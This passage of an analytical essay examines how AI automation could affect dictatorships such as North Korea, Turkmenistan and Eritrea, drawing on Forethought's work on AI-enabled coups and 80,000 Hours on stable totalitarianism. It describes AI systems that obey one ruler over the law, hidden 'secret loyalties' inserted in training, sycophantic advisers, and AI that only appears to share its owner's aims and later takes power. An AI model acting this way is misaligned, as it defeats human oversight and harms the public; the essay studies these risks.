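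All of this is a foreign agency's interpretation of photographs, protocol and public events. Some South Korean lawmakers think it is too early to call Kim Jong Un's daughter the successor. Experts quoted in ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026) doubt that elderly officials would accept a woman, and others think that naming an heir now would weaken Kim. A 13-year-old is a safer heir than an adult, since ambitious officers could hardly make her ruler against her father's wishes. If Kim died soon, though, somebody else would have to govern for her, and there would be a fight over who that should be.

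**Eritrea.** Isaias has avoided creating a rival by not naming an heir. In April 2012 he disappeared from public view for several weeks, and rumors of his death spread until he appeared on television to deny them. The country has no working constitution that says who would take over. According to Geopolitical Monitor, his death could set commanders against one another, each holding his own territory, and Ethiopia might step in to take back part of the coast.

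That outcome is possible but not certain. Eritrea's generals could settle on one of themselves within hours, as Turkmenistan's officials did in 2006, because a civil war would endanger all their businesses. If they failed to agree, rival commanders would need money and weapons, and Ethiopia, Egypt, Sudan and the Gulf states could supply both. Foreign governments would then have far more influence over who ruled Eritrea than they had over Isaias, and most of them would use it to secure a port or a border.

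## What would change if AI let a ruler need far fewer people?

Foreign governments could influence who rules Eritrea after Isaias because rival generals would need money and weapons. While he lives, those generals control the country for him, as guards, police and officials do for Kim Jong Un and the Berdymukhamedovs. Outsiders can try to bribe these people, frighten them or offer them asylum, though they seldom succeed. If machines with few human staff did the policing, surveillance and fighting, outsiders would have far fewer people to try to influence. No government has automated this work very far yet.

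### The argument that AI could replace soldiers and officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could greatly reduce a ruler's need for other people. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which gives each of them a little power, so a ruler has to keep earning their loyalty. A developer could instead train one AI system to obey a single person and then run a great many copies.

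The argument has four steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.
2. Armies and governments adopt these systems, and do it in a hurry if they fear that a rival will get there first.
3. The head of state gets the systems to put his orders ahead of the law. He is often the army's formal commander, so he can present this as ordinary obedience.
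4. He uses them to take or keep power. If people strike, machines do their work, and he can eventually replace even the allies who helped him.

A ruler would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the other units stayed out of the way.

Forethought writes mainly about coups, including coups in established democracies, but a dictator already holds power. The third step is the easiest for him, because nobody in North Korea could object to an army that obeys only Kim. The first is the hardest, because he has to wait for somebody else to invent the machines. Forethought designed its proposed safeguards for democracies. They include rules built into AI systems, independent audits and the use of several competing suppliers, and in Pyongyang or Asmara only a foreign supplier could insist on them.

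### Watching is easier to automate than arresting

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that these dangers depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then. AI has improved quickly since, especially at writing software and finding security flaws. That judgment is now dated for hacking and much office work, but it holds up better for physical work. No army has robots that can search an apartment block, guard a prison camp or hold a street against a crowd without human soldiers. Drones can find and hit targets, but people still have to supply and repair them.

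Robots would also cost a poor country more than conscripts. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. At $18, a robot working eight hours a day would cost about $4,300 a month, while for a long time Eritrea usually paid its conscripts about $33 a month. Even at $1 an hour, the robot would cost $240. The army also has to feed and house conscripts, which narrows the gap, but it is still large. A ruler as poor as Isaias might pay the difference for the sake of obedience.

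Surveillance is a better candidate for replacing people with AI because much of the work is reading text and looking at images. China's social media companies used to employ thousands of people to check posts that automatic filters had flagged, since users evaded the filters with puns, sarcasm and upside-down pictures of text. According to *AI in an iron grip*, an article by the exiled Russian investigative outlet The Insider, newer AI systems understand these tricks, and the companies now need people mainly to train the systems and decide the most sensitive political cases. Belarus has run face recognition on footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests and has jailed people years after they marched.

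Iran has come closest to enforcement without police. Its system compares camera images of women with uncovered hair against the national passport database, then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses. This works against people with money in the bank. It would do much less in a country where most people live on cash and rations, and even in Iran someone has to arrest a woman who ignores the summons.

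Russia's experience suggests that wanting such systems is not enough to get them working. By May 2026 it had connected only about 7 percent of its 15 million cameras to AI, The Insider reports. Its security service, the FSB, also ordered a program called Spider to read the media, pick out activists and forecast protests. The contractor, which had won large state contracts through ties to former senior officials, could not make the program work. FSB officers still compile their daily summaries with older tools.

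North Korea is the only one of the three countries for which there is good evidence of AI use, and most of that evidence is about how it gets money. Its computer workers use AI to write false résumés and to change their faces and voices in video interviews for remote jobs. Its hackers use AI to write malicious code and convincing emails, and they stole a record $2.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 60 percent of the worldwide total, according to The Insider. The hackers were already very good at stealing cryptocurrency before the current AI tools existed, so nobody can say how much AI added to the total. AI may eventually reduce the income from remote jobs, if foreign companies give routine programming to AI systems instead of hiring remote workers.

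There is much less evidence that Kim uses AI against his own people. The Insider includes North Korea among governments building AI into their systems of control, but its North Korean examples all concern fraud, spying and theft. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones, but outsiders do not know how much of the flying or targeting the AI did. North Korea's computing power is also limited. It relies on older or smuggled chips from the American companies Nvidia and Qualcomm, and its engineers adapt AI programs to run on them.

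The Insider has no examples from Turkmenistan or Eritrea. Turkmenistan's internet filters were crude when researchers tested them in 2022, and Eritrea has very little internet to filter, so both governments probably still depend almost entirely on people. But neither lets outsiders check, and a foreign company could have installed a modern camera system in Ashgabat without anyone abroad knowing what it can do.

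### A toy model of sanctions on an automated state

Invented numbers can show how automation would change the effect of sanctions. Suppose a ruler survives as long as the revenue that sanctions leave him covers two costs, the pay of his supporters and his equipment:

(1 − share of revenue lost) × revenue ≥ pay + equipment

Suppose a ruler takes in $2.0 billion a year and spends $1.2 billion on pay and $0.3 billion on equipment. He can lose $0.5 billion, or 25 percent of his revenue, and still cover his spending. If AI let him cut pay by nine-tenths, to $0.12 billion, while the cost of equipment doubled to $0.6 billion, he would spend only $0.72 billion and could lose 64 percent. But if the equipment cost $1.38 billion, it would use up everything he saved on pay, and he could again lose only 25 percent.

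Sanctions can also make equipment more expensive, because smugglers charge for the risk they take. The last column of the table shows the case where sanctions both cut revenue and double the price of equipment.

| Ruler | Pay | Equipment | Largest loss of revenue he survives | The same if equipment costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on people | 1.2 | 0.3 | 25% | 10% |
| Automated, cheap machines | 0.12 | 0.6 | 64% | 34% |
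| Automated, expensive machines | 0.12 | 1.38 | 25% | None: he can't pay even with all his revenue |

Pressure through patronage weakens in both automated cases, because pay is now a small part of the budget. Equipment takes up 83 percent of the ruler's spending with cheap machines and 92 percent with expensive ones, up from 20 percent. Pressure on imported inputs may therefore matter more than it did, but the ruler with cheap machines is better off than the ruler with soldiers even after the price of equipment doubles. If his revenue were untouched, that price would have to more than triple to bring him down.

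The model leaves out a good deal. Real rulers can cut pay and see who complains, and they can fall for reasons unrelated to money. Equipment also lasts, whereas soldiers can go home the week their pay stops. If machines wear out evenly over five years and a ruler can't replace any, he still has 40 percent of them after three years, which gives him time to find a smuggler.

How well foreign governments could block the machines depends on how many a ruler needs. North Korea's coal trade involved millions of tons, and satellites could photograph the ships, but a chip worth thousands of dollars fits in a coat pocket. American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and some of its executives of helping to smuggle servers worth more than 2.5 billion euros to China through front companies in Southeast Asia, The Insider reports. If that happened in the trade the United States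 watches most closely, a small dictatorship could surely get enough chips to run its cameras. An army of robots would take far more hardware, plus motors, batteries and spare parts, and would be much easier to notice.

### Fewer people to defect, desert or tell the truth

Some rulers have fallen in the last 15 years because their soldiers would not fight for them. Egypt's army would not save Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and many of Bashar al-Assad's soldiers went home in 2024. Machines that worked as intended would have kept following orders. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and that check does not depend on sanctions or on any foreign government. Losing it would probably matter more than any change in the ruler's budget.

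Outsiders would also know less. Much of what the world knows about Room 39, the Kims' fund for buying loyalty, comes from people who worked for it and left. Refugees describe national service in Eritrea, and exile journalists rely on sources inside Turkmenistan's ministries. If a government ran its prisons with a tenth of the present staff, there would be a tenth as many guards who might one day talk to a UN investigator. Hackers might still steal its records, but outsiders could rely less on people coming forward with information.

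The ruler would also lose people who keep him informed. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than competence, and they are more likely to let him make a disastrous decision. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait, both of which led foreign armies to attack the ruler responsible.

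AI could make a ruler's decisions better or worse. The dictator in the model has to choose between loyalty and competence because a capable subordinate is also a capable rival. An AI adviser that was both able and obedient would remove that dilemma, and he might make fewer blunders. But developers have found that AI systems easily learn to tell people what they want to hear, and a ruler who punishes bad news is likely to want an adviser that never delivers any. He would then still get bad advice, with fewer people around who might correct it. His neighbors would face a more durable tyrant if the advice was good and one more likely to start a war if it was bad.

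### Would he still need his people?

The three governments need people's labor as well as their obedience. Eritrea relies on conscripts, Turkmenistan on cotton pickers and North Korea on workers abroad. This gives people very little influence, but it somewhat limits what the governments can do. Isaias can't let everyone of military age leave, and officials in Turkmenistan have to decide how many doctors they can spare at harvest time.

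Forethought compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. Governments funded by a resource tend to be less accountable than those that have to tax their citizens, and a government that taxed a few highly productive AI companies might be less accountable too. Turkmenistan already shows how this works, since its government let wages lose most of their value during the gas crisis and the fields still produced gas.

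If machines could also farm, mine and build, a famine would hurt the ruler even less than North Korea's hurt Kim Jong Il. Strikes and some kinds of foreign pressure would also lose their force. If consumers boycotted cotton picked by forced laborers, for example, the ruler could hand the picking to machines and go on mistreating people in other ways. The pickers would still benefit, though, and a boycott that led Turkmenistan to pick its cotton by machine would have achieved what its organizers wanted.

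None of the three countries is near the point where AI would let its ruler need far fewer people. They are poor partly because their governments have driven out or neglected the educated people who could run an automated economy, and labor in all three costs very little. The danger is greater for a rich country that automates first and later falls under a dictator.

### Who would inherit the machines?

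When a ruler dies, the people around him usually agree on a successor, and automation would change who those people are. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could remove the problem of succession. A ruler might give an AI system control of the army, the police and the state's computers and direct it to pursue his aims after he dies. The system could check its digital copies for errors, so its goals might stay the same for centuries. Kim Il Sung seems to have had a similar ambition, since he reportedly spent public money on longevity research and took transfusions of young people's blood.

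This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it depends on AI that can run a country without supervision and never drift from its instructions or misread them. A dictator would have to trust it with everything and could not correct it after his death.

More ordinarily, the ruler might leave the command codes to an heir. That would make a family succession easier than it was for Serdar Berdymukhamedov or Kim Jong Un, because no general or head of the guard could block it, and the heir would have fewer dangerous allies to purge afterward. But an heir who held the codes while the ruler was alive could use them against him, a risk Isaias avoids by naming nobody. If the ruler kept the codes to himself and died suddenly, power might go to whoever had physical control of the computers. Twenty generals can settle a succession in a meeting because each has troops and would lose by a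 war. A few technicians suddenly in command of an entire army would not be used to settling disputes that way, and foreign governments would have little idea whom to contact.

### Can such a regime last while it has rivals?

80,000 Hours asks what it would take for a totalitarian regime, one that tries to subject the whole population to the state, to last for thousands of years. It thinks such regimes have fallen to a mix of war or competition with other states, resistance at home, and changes of heart after a leader died or left. A regime that wanted to last forever would have to end all three. In practice it would have to deal with rival states first, because a state that is competing can't stop developing and changing. 80,000 Hours describes how a large lead in AI might let one country conquer the rest, or use threats to make them adopt its policies or hand over control of critical systems.

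The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in a chapter he excerpted on the economics website Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan's explanation is that a totalitarian system depends on successors who still believe in it. Letting future leaders and scientists see freer countries demoralizes them, but shutting them in makes the country fall behind. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, and concludes that the great political danger is a move toward world government, since a world state would have no freer country beside it. John Alcorn, a reader of Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, sums up the Soviet part of the argument as a "loss of nerve" that began after Stalin and ended with Gorbachev.

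The three regimes fit this theory badly. Kim Jong Un reportedly spent several years at school in Switzerland, and Serdar Berdymukhamedov studied and worked in Moscow and Geneva, but neither lost his nerve. Kim made the punishments for watching foreign films much harsher than they were under his father, who had traveled far less. Seeing a freer country may make a believer doubt, but an heir who expects to own his country has reasons besides belief to keep it closed.

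North Korea and Eritrea also show that a regime can fall far behind and survive. South Korea has become one of the richest countries in the world, yet the Kims remain in power because nuclear weapons, the threat to people in Seoul and China's interests make a poor North Korea as hard to attack as a prosperous one would be. Byman and Lind recall that General Gary Luck, the commander of American forces in Korea, declared in 1997 that the country would "disintegrate", and that a team of government and outside experts predicted the same year that the regime would collapse within five years.

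Rival states have therefore lived beside these regimes for decades, and neither side has ended the other. This counts against any claim that competition between states wears such regimes down quickly. It counts less against 80,000 Hours, which is concerned with thousands of years, and three survivors from a much larger group can't show how long such regimes typically last. The longer record also suggests that rivals remove regimes that attack other countries, as Nazi Germany, imperial Japan, Mussolini's Italy and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge did before they were defeated in war. A ruler who harms only his own people has much less to fear from other states.

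Estimates of the chance of permanent tyranny are guesses, but they are closer together than they look. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism at under 1 percent over roughly the next century. If Caplan's 5 percent were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would be about half a percent per century. The two estimates describe somewhat different outcomes, since 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that rules only a large part of the world. Agreement between two guesses also isn't strong evidence for either.

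80,000 Hours says its figure is low partly because it expects other countries to resist any attempt at permanent rule. The three cases only partly support this expectation. Countries resisted North Korea's invasion of the South and Eritrea's help to armed groups in Somalia, but they did very little about how either government treats its own people. They would probably resist a dictator who tried to dominate the world with AI, but would be more likely to trade with one who ruled only his own country.

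### Where the comparison breaks down

The three regimes are small, poor and technologically backward, and a country that led the world in AI might be none of these things.

| | North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea | A dictatorship that leads in AI | Likely effect on outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Small; other countries lose little by cutting trade | Large; sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them | Weaker |
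| Technology | Buys, smuggles or does without | Makes its own machines, or controls the companies that do | Weaker |
| Military threat | Mostly to neighbors, though North Korea's missiles may reach further | Possibly to every other country | More reason to resist, less ability |
| Protecting state | Needs China, Russia or both | May need nobody | No protector whose troubles could bring it down |
| Starting point | Already closed, with no legal opposition | Possibly a democracy, with courts, rich opponents and a free press | More resistance at home, at least early on |

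The American and Chinese governments come closest to the second column. Forethought warns that if AI progress became very fast, people who staged a successful coup in the leading country might go on to control the rest of the world. In that case Eritrea's example would be of little help, because the states that put pressure on Eritrea would themselves be under pressure. The last row is the most hopeful, because opponents in a democracy have money, lawyers, newspapers and the habit of saying no, and a would-be dictator would have to beat them while his automated army was still incomplete.

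The comparison works better for a country that buys AI from abroad. A dictator of a small state who buys cameras, drones and software from a large one depends on it much as a dictator who sells it all his gas does. The lessons about suppliers, smuggling and states that protect dictators should apply to him fairly well, and there will be many more rulers like him than rulers of countries that lead in AI.

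### Suppliers, engineers and the machines themselves

Skeptics can reply that no ruler ever stops depending on other people. A ruler who used AI would rely on those who make, maintain and program the machines instead of on thousands of officers.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their sale. Companies that provide AI services can also refuse customers. In February 2026 OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, though the wider operation also used Chinese AI models, according to The Insider. A ruler can avoid such refusals by downloading a published model and running it on a network cut off from the internet, where no foreign company can track or disable it. He would still need new chips when the old ones failed.

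A supplier with real power over a dictator might not use it to help his people. According to The Insider, China could eventually sell complete surveillance systems with nothing American in them, which would leave Beijing with most of the influence over the buyers. China already has that kind of influence over Turkmenistan through gas and over North Korea through oil, but has never publicly demanded that either government free its prisoners.

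A buyer might worry more about sabotage. Forethought describes secret loyalties, hidden training that makes an AI system serve someone other than its apparent owner. It says a foreign adversary could insert them. Kim could hardly be sure that an army of Chinese robots would fire on Chinese soldiers. A ruler with good reason to fear this may keep human troops long after machines could replace them, and the supplier would gain leverage over him without doing anything.

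The people who keep the AI systems running might become the ruler's new key supporters, and they would be hard to replace. A ruler who fills 1,000 posts from a million candidates can keep his supporters loyal for little money, because each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his post under a rival. If he needs 50 engineers and only 200 people in the country can do the job, that chance rises to one in four, so an engineer can ask for more and has less to fear from a change of ruler. Foreign governments could also offer an engineer a career, which they can't offer a secret policeman.

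North Korea would probably guard its AI engineers and hold their families hostage, as it does with officials it sends abroad. That has worked well enough for its nuclear scientists. The stronger objection to the idea that a ruler would still depend on engineers comes from Forethought, which expects AI eventually to do their work too. If Forethought is right, that dependence would last only while machines can fight and police but can't yet maintain and improve themselves. Nobody knows how long that period would be, and foreign governments that hoped to recruit engineers would have to do it before the period ended.

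Soldiers disobey for many different reasons, while copies of one program tend to fail in the same way. Suppose an army has ten units, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five units fail together is less than one in 10,000. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, it is one in 20. This comparison makes human armies look too reliable, because desertion spreads, as it did in Assad's army. But a hacker who found the software flaw could cause the failure on purpose, and Forethought points out that military systems designed by the same AI might share many such flaws. Foreign intelligence agencies would then have a way to disarm a ruler that they never had against a human army. They would have to be very careful if that ruler had nuclear weapons.

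The ruler could buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that no single flaw or traitor could disable them all. Kim Jong Il had several security agencies watch the army and each other for much the same reason. Using several systems would cost more, and each would need its own engineers and supplier, so the ruler would have to trust more people again.

The ruler would also have to trust the AI. Forethought considers the possibility that a ruler seizes power with AI systems that only appear to share his aims, and that they later take power from him. A general who plans a coup has to recruit people, and somebody may inform on him, but copies of one AI system might not need to be recruited. A ruler who had dismissed most of his officers would also have few people left to warn him or fight for him.
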